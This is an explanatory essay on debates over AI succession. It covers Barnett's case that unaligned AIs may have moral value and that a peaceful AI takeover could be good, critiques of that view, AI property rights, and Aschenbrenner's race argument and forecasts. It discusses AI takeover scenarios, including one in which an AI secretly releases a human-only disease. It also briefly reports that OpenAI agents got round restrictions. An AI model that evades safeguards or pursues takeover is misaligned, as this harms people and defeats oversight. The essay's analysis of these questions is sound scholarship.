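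He also doubts that humans would do much good with the future if they kept control of it. Barnett (2023) points out in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that the median American household spent about 3 per cent of its budget on gifts and charity in 2019, and that most people keep eating meat even when animal suffering troubles them. AIs that did what people wanted would mostly make people richer, and Barnett sees little evidence that wealth has made people more generous. If AIs worked better when they could suffer, their owners might well let them suffer.

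Barnett makes the argument most fully in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (April 2024). It concludes that from an impartial utilitarian standpoint, alignment work may be roughly neutral, because AIs could satisfy their own preferences as well as they could satisfy ours. He argues that nobody has given good reasons to think a future run by AIs would be worse, but he does not claim it would be better. He also says that alignment is clearly valuable to people alive today, and he generally supports it, but he rejects a long delay for the sake of the species. Someone who valued the species above its members might postpone a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result.

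The conclusion depends heavily on utilitarianism. Barnett observes that most people want to keep wild places wild, whereas a utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centres full of happy digital minds. He offers this as an example of how unaligned AIs might do more good than humans, but many readers will take it as a reason to doubt utilitarianism.

### Christiano's company and Hanson's descendants

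The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the question in 2018, in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he considered whether such an AI might be valuable by human standards as well as its own. An AI could disobey its operator and still share many human concerns, for instance if it came from a simulated civilisation like ours. One reader objected that anyone who would hand the universe to such an AI, rather than run a 10 per cent risk of extinction, must be counting on it to be friendly. That is true, but an AI can be friendly without obeying its operator.

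Christiano is much less hopeful than Barnett about the AIs that people are likely to build. He thinks optimists picture AIs as children who will grow up to make strange new art. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. His position allows for a good unaligned successor but gives no reason to expect one by default.

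Barnett answers that an automated PepsiCo could still be conscious and enjoy its profits. He also thinks that training on human writing makes such narrow goals unlikely. But developers train models further on graded tasks like those Mechanize sells, and this later training is closer to the pressures on a company than to a child's upbringing. Nobody yet knows which kind of training will shape the goals of advanced AIs more.

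The economist Robin Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants. He accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an outsider and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. His complaint has some merit. If people a thousand years ago had been able to set our values, most of us would be worse off. But parents who accept that their children will disagree with them still try to raise them not to be cruel. Hanson's argument is a reason to tolerate unfamiliar values, but it doesn't show that AIs will have values worth tolerating.

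Not all pessimists object to a strange future. Soares has written that he would count it as a win if the future were full of weird artificial minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. But he expects AI to make the future desolate, without fun of any kind. He and Hanson could agree about which futures are good and still disagree about what AIs will do.

### Is having goals enough?

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as Bales explains in *Against Willing Servitude*. People have moral status, unlike rocks. One objection to Barnett is that having goals is not enough to give a being moral status. A thermostat behaves as though it wanted the room at 20 degrees, and a plant turns towards the light, but frustrating these apparent goals does not wrong the thermostat or the plant.

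Barnett replies that advanced AIs will have far richer preferences than thermostats do, because customers will pay for AIs that can plan and act like people. He adds that people who fear AI usually assume this too, since an AI with no goals would have no reason to seize power. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIs will be mere tools. But an AI only has to act as if it wanted something to pose a risk of takeover. A very capable AI could do that without anything mattering to it, and so without having moral status.

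The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza make a more careful argument in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve the same consideration. The argument is hard to reject, but it applies only to AIs that are like us in the relevant ways, and it does not show that an AI built to write software would be one of them.

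For many people, the relevant difference would be conscious experience. If an AI has no such experience, nothing can be pleasant or painful for it, and a galaxy full of such AIs might contain no more value than an empty one. Barnett thinks advanced AIs probably will be conscious. Humans and octopuses are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may arise fairly easily in any mind that has to perceive, plan and act. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer could in principle process information in the same way.

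The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to keep a vulnerable body alive, and their consciousness may depend on something they share and AIs lack. One reader of Barnett's essay also explained that many people in AI safety are unmoved by such examples because they think of intelligence as skill in reaching goals, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as separate features of human minds. On this view, an AI could be far better than us at reaching goals and have none of those features.

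Conscious AIs could also suffer. The same reader suspected that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent workers, and worried that an AI civilisation could contain a great deal of both. Carlsmith argues in *The stakes of AI moral status* that the possible scale of such suffering is a reason to take the question of AIs' moral status seriously. Anyone who judges a future by the experiences in it has to consider whether AIs' experiences would be good or bad, as well as whether they would have any.

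### The same two futures on three moral views

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the moral view. In one future, humans stay in charge, the 8 billion people alive today live another 50 years on average, and the population is 10 billion throughout the following 10,000 years. In the other, AIs kill everyone at once, and 100 billion AIs live for the same 10,000 years. Suppose preferences are equally satisfied in every year of life, and that the humans in the first future use only machines that have no desires or feelings. The figures below are in trillions of years of life, and *p* is the chance that the AIs are conscious and enjoy their lives as much as people do.

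| What counts | Humans stay in charge | AIs replace humans | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| All satisfied preferences | 100.4 | 1,000 | AIs |
| The lives of people alive today | 0.4 | 0 | Humans |
| Conscious experience | 100.4 | 1,000 × *p* | Humans if *p* is below about 10 per cent, otherwise AIs |

The first view favours the AIs only because there are ten times as many of them. The second, a person-affecting view, gives no weight to anyone who does not yet exist. The third depends on a question that science cannot yet answer. A risk-averse person might want much better odds than 10 per cent before giving up a hundred trillion years of human life for AIs that may feel nothing.

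If the AIs took over peacefully and their medicine let people live another 100 years rather than 50, the person-affecting view would favour the AIs instead, by 0.8 to 0.4. On that view, who runs the world hardly matters as long as the people alive today do well.

The assumption about machines matters even more. Barnett expects a human-run economy to use about as many conscious AIs as an AI-run one, because both would build whatever works most efficiently. If 100 billion AIs lived equally good lives in both futures, the human-run future would be better on all three views, because it would also contain humans. The AI-run future would be better on satisfied preferences only if AIs under human rule got less than about 90 per cent of what they would get under their own. That could easily happen if people treated AIs as badly as they treat farm animals.

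### What living people are owed

Barnett agrees that it would be a moral disaster if AI killed everyone alive. But he thinks it would not be far worse than the same billions of people dying of old age over several decades, which will happen anyway without radical life extension.

Most moral traditions treat killing someone very differently from failing to save them, and they don't let the killer make up for it by creating someone happy. People who die of old age have also usually had time to raise children and finish some of what they started. Barnett's best reply is that old and sick people have claims too, and many of them would die because of a delay. That is a serious argument against a long delay, but it doesn't show that creating contented successors would make up for killing the living.

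He also tries to show that ordinary people care little about the human species. In his first scenario, everyone alive today lives a century in utopia and dies painlessly, and conscious aliens then inherit the world. In the second, everyone lives two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans take over. He suspects most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the scenarios also differ enormously in how well people alive today fare. A fairer test would give them the same century in both scenarios and change only whether humans or aliens came next.

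One commenter argued that the living also have duties to the next generation, because they inherited institutions and promises from their ancestors on the understanding that they would pass them on. On this view, the living have no right to trade away their descendants' influence. Barnett finds it odd to care so much about an abstract category like the species, but many people who care about the future are thinking of their own grandchildren. Even a view that counts only the living has to give some weight to what they want for those grandchildren.

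### What no later mind would recover

Another reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, named Rohin, used a small model to explain why people who care about particular values should want humans to stay in charge. Suppose a million sets of values are possible, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including his own. If aligned AIs give all 1,000 equal weight, his values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI picks some number *S* of the million at random. The chance that it picks his is *S*/1,000,000, and if it does, it gives them a weight of 1/*S*. The expected weight is

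*S*/1,000,000 × 1/*S* = 1/1,000,000,

or a thousand times less, whatever *S* is.

The model assumes that an AI's values are unrelated to ours, an assumption Barnett rejects. If training on human writing meant that half of an AI's values came from humanity's 1,000 values and half were random, the expected weight would be about 1/2,000, half of what aligned AIs would give. So the loss could be a factor of a thousand or a factor of two, depending on how many of their values AIs get from human writing.

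Barnett answered that future generations will also change their values, so anyone who fears this loss should fear their own descendants almost as much. Rohin replied that he shares far more background with future humans than with AIs, and he is surely right. Children, like AIs, get their ideas from a culture, but they also need food, affection and company, and those needs have kept some human concerns stable for a very long time.

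In a related objection, a commenter named Ryan argued that it may not matter that most people are selfish, because nearly all the value in the future will come from people who deliberately try to create it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* records his view that only a tiny fraction of computing power will go towards economic production. Suppose humans spend 99 per cent of their resources on themselves and 1 per cent on creating good lives, and that a unit of resources does 1,000 times as much good when it is spent deliberately on doing good. The selfish spending is then worth 0.99 and the altruistic spending 10, so the altruistic spending produces about 91 per cent of the total value. On this view, Barnett's figure of 3 per cent for gifts and charity would be a reason for hope.

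Barnett sees no reason why altruistic spending should be so much more effective than selfish spending. An AI that makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons does as much good, in utilitarian terms, as one that makes another AI happy. Ryan answered that selfish beings have little reason to create others, so there would be far fewer of them. Neither had much evidence for his guess about what AIs would do with their wealth. But Ryan's argument shows that a survey of how the median household spends its money is weak evidence about where most of the good in a rich future would come from.

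### Kulveit's criticism

Jan Kulveit attacked the moral part of the Mechanize founders' essay. He said they promised medical cures but avoided saying what humans would do in a fully automated economy, or what they themselves believe about ethics. As he understood it, at least one of them does not believe in consciousness but thinks AIs deserve moral concern simply for having goals. Kulveit thought this philosophy led them to welcome replacement by almost any AI and to regard the end of humanity as no great loss.

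The published record supports part of the charge. The founders say almost nothing in their joint essay about Barnett's moral views, which bear directly on whether to hurry. Barnett does base moral worth on preferences and does not require human-like pleasure or pain. But he speaks of "meaningful preferences" in a sophisticated mind, has argued at length that AIs will probably be conscious, and calls the death of everyone alive a disaster. Kulveit's description fits Barnett's view of the human species much better than his view of the people alive today. Besiroglu and Erdil did not write those posts, so it would also be unfair to attribute Barnett's view to them.

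Barnett conceded in the thread that an earlier comment of his had not clearly distinguished AIs taking power by force, which he considers wrong, from people gradually handing it over through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral. He quoted another of his comments, from 2023, that called a peaceful AI takeover good. Another participant, who had himself doubted until recently that consciousness is real, objected to blaming such doubt for a willingness to see AIs replace people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had similar doubts about consciousness and did not want AIs to replace people.

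Others asked whether a lawful handover would be harmless. Without breaking a law, AIs might buy up farmland for other uses until many people could not feed themselves, or come to own all rights to water. Barnett said that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but that AI would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. His defence of peaceful succession therefore depends on the same economic forecast as the founders' case for life after wages, and if that forecast is wrong, a peaceful handover could still leave people hungry.

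### How far AI property rights go

Barnett wants AIs to have legal freedoms, such as owning property, for both moral and practical reasons. He compares humans in a world of free AIs to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance while many grew richer. He would introduce the freedoms gradually, keep some controls on AIs, and restrict any AI that proved dangerous. Barnett (2025) argues in *AI welfare vs. AI rights* that only protecting AIs from harm would treat them as passive dependants, as the law treats children.

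Other advocates of property rights for AIs don't rely on the claim that AIs matter morally. Guive Assadi, who now runs what remains of Mechanize, defends these rights in *The case for AI property rights* as a way to prevent a violent revolt, since AIs with savings would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed. Like Barnett, Assadi thinks the fear of setting a precedent would discourage AIs from seizing human property, even when they could do it easily. *AI Rights for Human Safety* likewise recommends giving AIs economic rights of the kind companies have, which don't require the holder to matter for its own sake. It argues that giving AIs only a right not to be needlessly harmed would do little to protect humans.

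Assadi adds that AI property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If an AI owned its wages, its developer would have to persuade it to pay for its own training and operation. The easiest way might be to build AIs that love to pay. Bales argues that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy, which is a moral reason against creating them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Giving AIs property rights in order to protect humans could therefore encourage the treatment that Barnett's moral argument condemns.

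In a comment on Barnett's essay on autonomy, Lukas Finnveden asked how AIs would get any money if they were free. Developers can copy an AI at will, so competition would drive its wages down to the cost of running it. Aristocrats lost their dominance because other people earned and saved, which AIs on subsistence wages could not do. Advocates of property rights for AIs therefore face a dilemma. AIs that own almost nothing have little stake in the law, but AIs that earn enough to have a large stake may end up owning most of the economy, and humans would then depend on them to keep respecting human property.

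Another critic compared the proposal to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. He argued that whatever the law allowed, some AIs would gain by secretly breaking it, for instance by releasing a disease that harms only humans. Barnett replied that very few goals require crime, and that most AIs could get more by trading. He may be right about most AIs, but a single AI that secretly released such a disease could kill a large part of humanity.

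### Keeping the choice open

Several readers thought that uncertainty favours human control. People who stay in charge can still hand over the world if they later conclude that AIs deserve to inherit it, but if AIs take it first and turn out to feel nothing, nobody may be able to take it back. One reader pointed out that a society which had fixed its values for ever 200 years ago might still have slavery, so it makes sense not to settle the matter on today's understanding.

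Barnett answers that waiting is also a choice. The people who wait will grow old and die, and a new generation will decide in their place. He also doubts that humans would use the option well, since few try to do the most good. These are fair objections to waiting, especially for people who are already old. But a new generation of humans would still have both options, including the one Barnett prefers, and would probably know more about which AIs are conscious.

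His own best thought experiment also supports waiting. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and rewrite the child's mind if it develops wishes of its own. Most people would be horrified, and he asks why they accept the same plan for AIs. But the parents could avoid the wrong by not creating such a child, and a child who never exists has no complaint. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that once people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep humans safe without mistreating the AIs. Developers could avoid that conflict, at least for a while, by waiting to build such AIs until they can recognise them and know what they would owe them.

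## What did Leopold Aschenbrenner argue, and does the case for a national race hold?

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it matters enormously who controls superintelligence, and he wants it to be the United States and its allies, whereas Barnett doubts that it matters much whether humans or AIs run the future. Aschenbrenner accepts much of what the AI safety community says about the danger. He wants to hurry because he fears that China will build superintelligence first, and he thinks a country that is far enough ahead has time to be careful.

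### From alignment research to dismissal

Aschenbrenner won a grant at 17 from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. While at Columbia he interned at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, and wrote his growth paper with Trammell. He next worked for the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed overnight. Goldman reports that he later told Dwarkesh Patel the collapse was "incredibly tough".

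Four months after the collapse, Aschenbrenner (2023) complained in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that hardly anyone was working seriously on the problem. He counted about 300 alignment researchers against at least 100,000 people in machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members in a company of 400. He thought much of the research was too theoretical, or would fail once models became more capable than the people checking them. He wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use.

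Aschenbrenner's post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* already contained two ideas that shaped his later essay, that a big enough effort could solve alignment and that too much caution might make America lose a race. He worried that unclear evidence about safety might lead people to block a system they ought to deploy, for instance "to beat China". One reader replied that faith in a solution is dangerous because it encourages companies to push ahead before anyone has found one. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that more money and machine learning talent would be enough.

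OpenAI hired Aschenbrenner for its new superalignment team later in 2023. That December, he and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which tested whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model. Nobody has a superhuman AI to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

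They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, it has recovered half the gap.

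On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Adding a training term that rewarded the stronger model for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. In chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. The worst results came from reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, where the stronger models usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap.

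The method did worst on reward modelling, the test task most like the real one, since it is a central step in how companies align chatbots today. Burns and colleagues also noted that the real problem may be harder than their tests, because their large models had read a great deal of human writing at the level the tests required, whereas no such record exists of superhuman work. The paper is good evidence that researchers can study the problem by experiment, as Aschenbrenner had urged, but much weaker evidence that they will solve it in time.

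According to Goldman, Aschenbrenner says the "leak" OpenAI fired him for was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the company. He thinks OpenAI really fired him over his security memo. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

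### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that current trends would lead to AGI by about 2027. AGI would automate AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and the first state to have it could dominate the rest. He concluded that the United States should protect its laboratories from spies, build its data centres at home and solve alignment, and he expected the government to take charge of AGI development before superintelligence arrived.

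Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measures its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
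| Total orders of magnitude | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

A hundred times more computing power and algorithms a hundred times more efficient together give 10,000 times more effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. Those are Aschenbrenner's separate best guesses, but he gives a total of five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase. The total would be about five if he counted from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, because his two trends together add one order of magnitude a year and the end of 2027 is 5.3 years after that date. It would also be five if some company built the $100 billion cluster that he called merely plausible.

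The trend in algorithms is based partly on work by Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders. They had found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2021.

He expected a further gain from what he called "unhobbling", which means letting models use abilities they already have, by having them reason step by step, use a computer and work for longer. He supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, or 240,000 in a 40-hour week. Models in 2024 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently. If they could use millions, he reasoned, they could spend the equivalent of months on a problem. This was one of his better predictions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can complete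 half of the tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours.

The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is from effective compute to ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and expected another jump of the same size to produce a system more capable than someone with a PhD. But a machine's ability can't be measured in school ages, and GPT-4 could pass law exams while failing at things children find easy. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed far more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner conceded that the uncertainty was large and that progress might stall if laboratories ran out of training text.

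In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress in under a year. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is another five orders of magnitude. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he thought there would soon be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers.

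Adding researchers helps less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If a fifth of the time a research project takes cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires that fraction to be below a tenth. Aschenbrenner discussed this bottleneck and thought it would not prevent an intelligence explosion. He may be right, since clever researchers can also design experiments that need less computing power, but nobody has measured what fraction of the time cannot be shortened for AI research as a whole.

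### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's most precise forecasts concern data centres. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 to the equivalent of a million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. At one kilowatt per chip, the cluster would need 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 100 gigawatts in 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production.

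The 2026 figure was very accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating data center, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A year earlier, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put its predecessor, then the largest single-site cluster, at about 300 megawatts. The largest site's capacity therefore grew a little over threefold in a year, the pace Aschenbrenner assumed.

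His figure for 2030 looks much less likely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), as Epoch AI summarises it, found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. It estimates that if this continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and about $200 billion of hardware. The think tank IFP estimated about 5 gigawatts from American companies' plans. Starting from Colossus 2, four years of doubling would lead to 15 gigawatts, compared with 95 at Aschenbrenner's rate.

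Aschenbrenner underestimated investment in AI. He expected it to reach about $500 billion worldwide in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that those four companies alone planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects that year, up from $410 billion the year before. Some of this will go on warehouses and ordinary computing, but the total leaves out every other company and country. Spending by these four would have to grow by less than 40 per cent to reach the $1 trillion he expected the world to exceed in 2027.

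Aschenbrenner's most important forecast, that AI will be able to do all the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027, is not yet due. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure is far from an independent measurement.

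OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, giving AI agents questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. If OpenAI meets its target, Aschenbrenner's prediction will have been only a few months too early.

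### Secrets, alignment and "The Project"

Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories might soon have algorithms that gave them as much of an advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He argued that a spy could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Stealing a finished model would help a rival even more, he thought, because with a copy of an automated researcher it could start its own intelligence explosion at once. He wrote that the laboratories treated security as an afterthought, and had perhaps 12 to 24 months to fix it before they leaked the key breakthroughs.

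People who reject the rest of his essay can still accept this argument. A company that wants to pause needs to know that nobody else will carry on with a stolen copy of its model.

His treatment of alignment is more controversial. He called controlling superhuman AI an unsolved problem that researchers could solve, and expected developers to need extra time at critical moments, perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* praises his candour about how close the danger may be but disagrees that alignment is tractable. It also objects that his plan gives up on every world in which alignment fails, in exchange for better odds in the worlds where it succeeds. Aschenbrenner's implied answer is that America cannot safely stop while China continues, so this disagreement is also about the race.

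In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. *Summary of Situational Awareness* takes this to mean that the government will nationalise the research, which would make much of today's work on regulating AI companies irrelevant.

### The argument for a lead

Aschenbrenner compares the coming contest to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against at least 20,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if superintelligence produced a century of military progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years would give a country as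 large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks such a lead could even allow a country to find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* connects this claim to Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with such an advantage would keep it forever, since robot police would never refuse an order and no coup or uprising could succeed.

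He also argues that a longer lead would make the United States safer. A two-year lead would let it "cash in" part of that time to work on alignment, while a two-month lead would force it to rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a country could win the race by secretly breaking a treaty. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win, promising to share the benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone.

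### When does a lead buy safety?

A leader that spends its whole lead on safety launches just before its rival is ready, so its latest safe launch date depends on the rival's speed. Suppose the United States would have AGI in 48 months and China in 60, and each can see the other's progress.

| American policy | US ready (month) | China ready (month) | Lead to spend (months) | Latest US launch (month) |
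|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | 48 | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| Crash programme, China does not react | 36 | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| Crash programme, China launches its own | 36 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| Better security, which slows China | 48 | 72 | 24 | 72 |

If China ignores a crash programme, the total time for safety work doesn't increase, but researchers can spend more of it working with a finished system, which is when Bostrom thinks they learn most. If China responds, researchers lose 18 months and half their lead. Better security adds a year without speeding up development. These invented dates support Aschenbrenner's advice on security much more than his advice on speed.

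A leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied this problem in *Racing to the precipice*, years before Shulman went to work for Aschenbrenner's fund. In their model, each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals the level of safety that team kept.

With two teams that know each other's abilities, the result is easy to derive. Let *s* be the leader's level of safety, from 0 to 1, and let *L* be its lead as a share of the time that full safety takes. Let *e* be the enmity between the teams, where 0 means that neither minds who wins and 1 means that defeat is as bad as a catastrophe. A rival that stands aside can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which is then also its expected payoff. It stands aside only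 if

*s* − *L* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

Suppose full safety takes 12 months of work and each side regards defeat as a catastrophe. A leader with a two-month lead can then complete only a sixth of that work without falling behind, which leaves an 83 per cent chance of disaster. A leader with a two-year lead has time to complete all of it. Aschenbrenner is right that the difference between two months and two years could be decisive.

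But enmity matters as much as the lead. If each side thought defeat only half as bad, a six-month lead would be enough for full safety precautions instead of half. Aschenbrenner tells Americans that the winner will completely dominate the loser. Chinese leaders who believe him have a strong reason to take risks to avoid losing, so the United States would need a much longer lead to be safe.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the race are also reasons against it. In their view, a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race could also provoke a war, escape control or concentrate power at home. They think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it could be sure the other would also hold back.

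Whether the case for a national race holds depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that a safe American victory is worth 100 to the United States, a safe Chinese victory 20, and a disaster 0. Careful development carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If only one country races, it wins. If both race or both are careful, each has an even chance of winning.

| United States | China | Value to the US if racing carries a 30% risk | Value to the US if racing carries a 50% risk |
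|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 54 | 54 |
| Races | Careful | 70 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 42 | 30 |
| Careful | Races | 14 | 10 |

At a 30 per cent risk, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, so an agreement would need strict enforcement. At 50 per cent, it should race only if it expects China to. The threshold is 46 per cent, but it would fall to 28 per cent if a safe Chinese victory were worth 60 instead of 20. A government that thinks alignment is easy will therefore be tempted to cheat on an agreement, and one that fears disaster may worry that the other side is less afraid. Aschenbrenner is optimistic about alignment, which helps to explain why he thinks treaties would fail.

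In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage a state that bids for dominance. They describe a stand-off, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state can disable the other's most dangerous projects by hacking or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They argue that this threat should deter any state from trying to win outright.

Aschenbrenner foresaw the sabotage, writing that countries would have a strong incentive to strike enemy clusters before falling permanently behind. That incentive is a serious problem for his plan to offer China a deal once American victory is certain. China would then face the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell linked to war, and would have little reason to trust the offer. But deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know how far along the other is, and a wrong guess could start the war that deterrence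 was meant to prevent.

### Does predicting a race help to start it?

Some forum critics reply that there might be no arms race if influential people stopped talking about one. One critic compared Aschenbrenner to a mapmaker who draws a town where none exists. Traders go there because it is on the map, and a town grows up. Aschenbrenner's readers included investors, officials and people in the laboratories, who were unusually well placed to bring about a race.

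Aschenbrenner argues that the race will happen whatever anyone writes, because he expects rising AI revenue, huge data centres and programs that replace software engineers to alert Chinese leaders. Some evidence supports this. Before he published, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China's government had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

But competition over chips and industry is much less dangerous than a crash programme for superintelligence, and he was inconsistent about whether such a programme had started. In his introduction, he says the AGI race has begun. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, however, he writes of what China will do "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". There he is predicting a future race, which other people's actions could still affect.

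Five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The idea had moved quickly from San Francisco to Washington, though the timing does not prove that Aschenbrenner persuaded the commission. The commission's reports are public, so officials in Beijing can read them too.

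### Autumn 2026

Amodei had also argued for a democratic lead over China, and said in 2024 that it should give the allies "robust military superiority". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

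A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it would lose much more ground if it slowed down and its competitors didn't. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, in the model in *Racing to the precipice*, the leading team takes more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

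OpenAI paused training of its latest models that autumn after its agents got round restrictions, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. These decisions show that competition does not always force a leading company to ignore a visible problem. They are weaker evidence about what a government would do if it thought a rival state was about to overtake it.

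On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Days before signing, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would become involved, but private companies still build and own the models.

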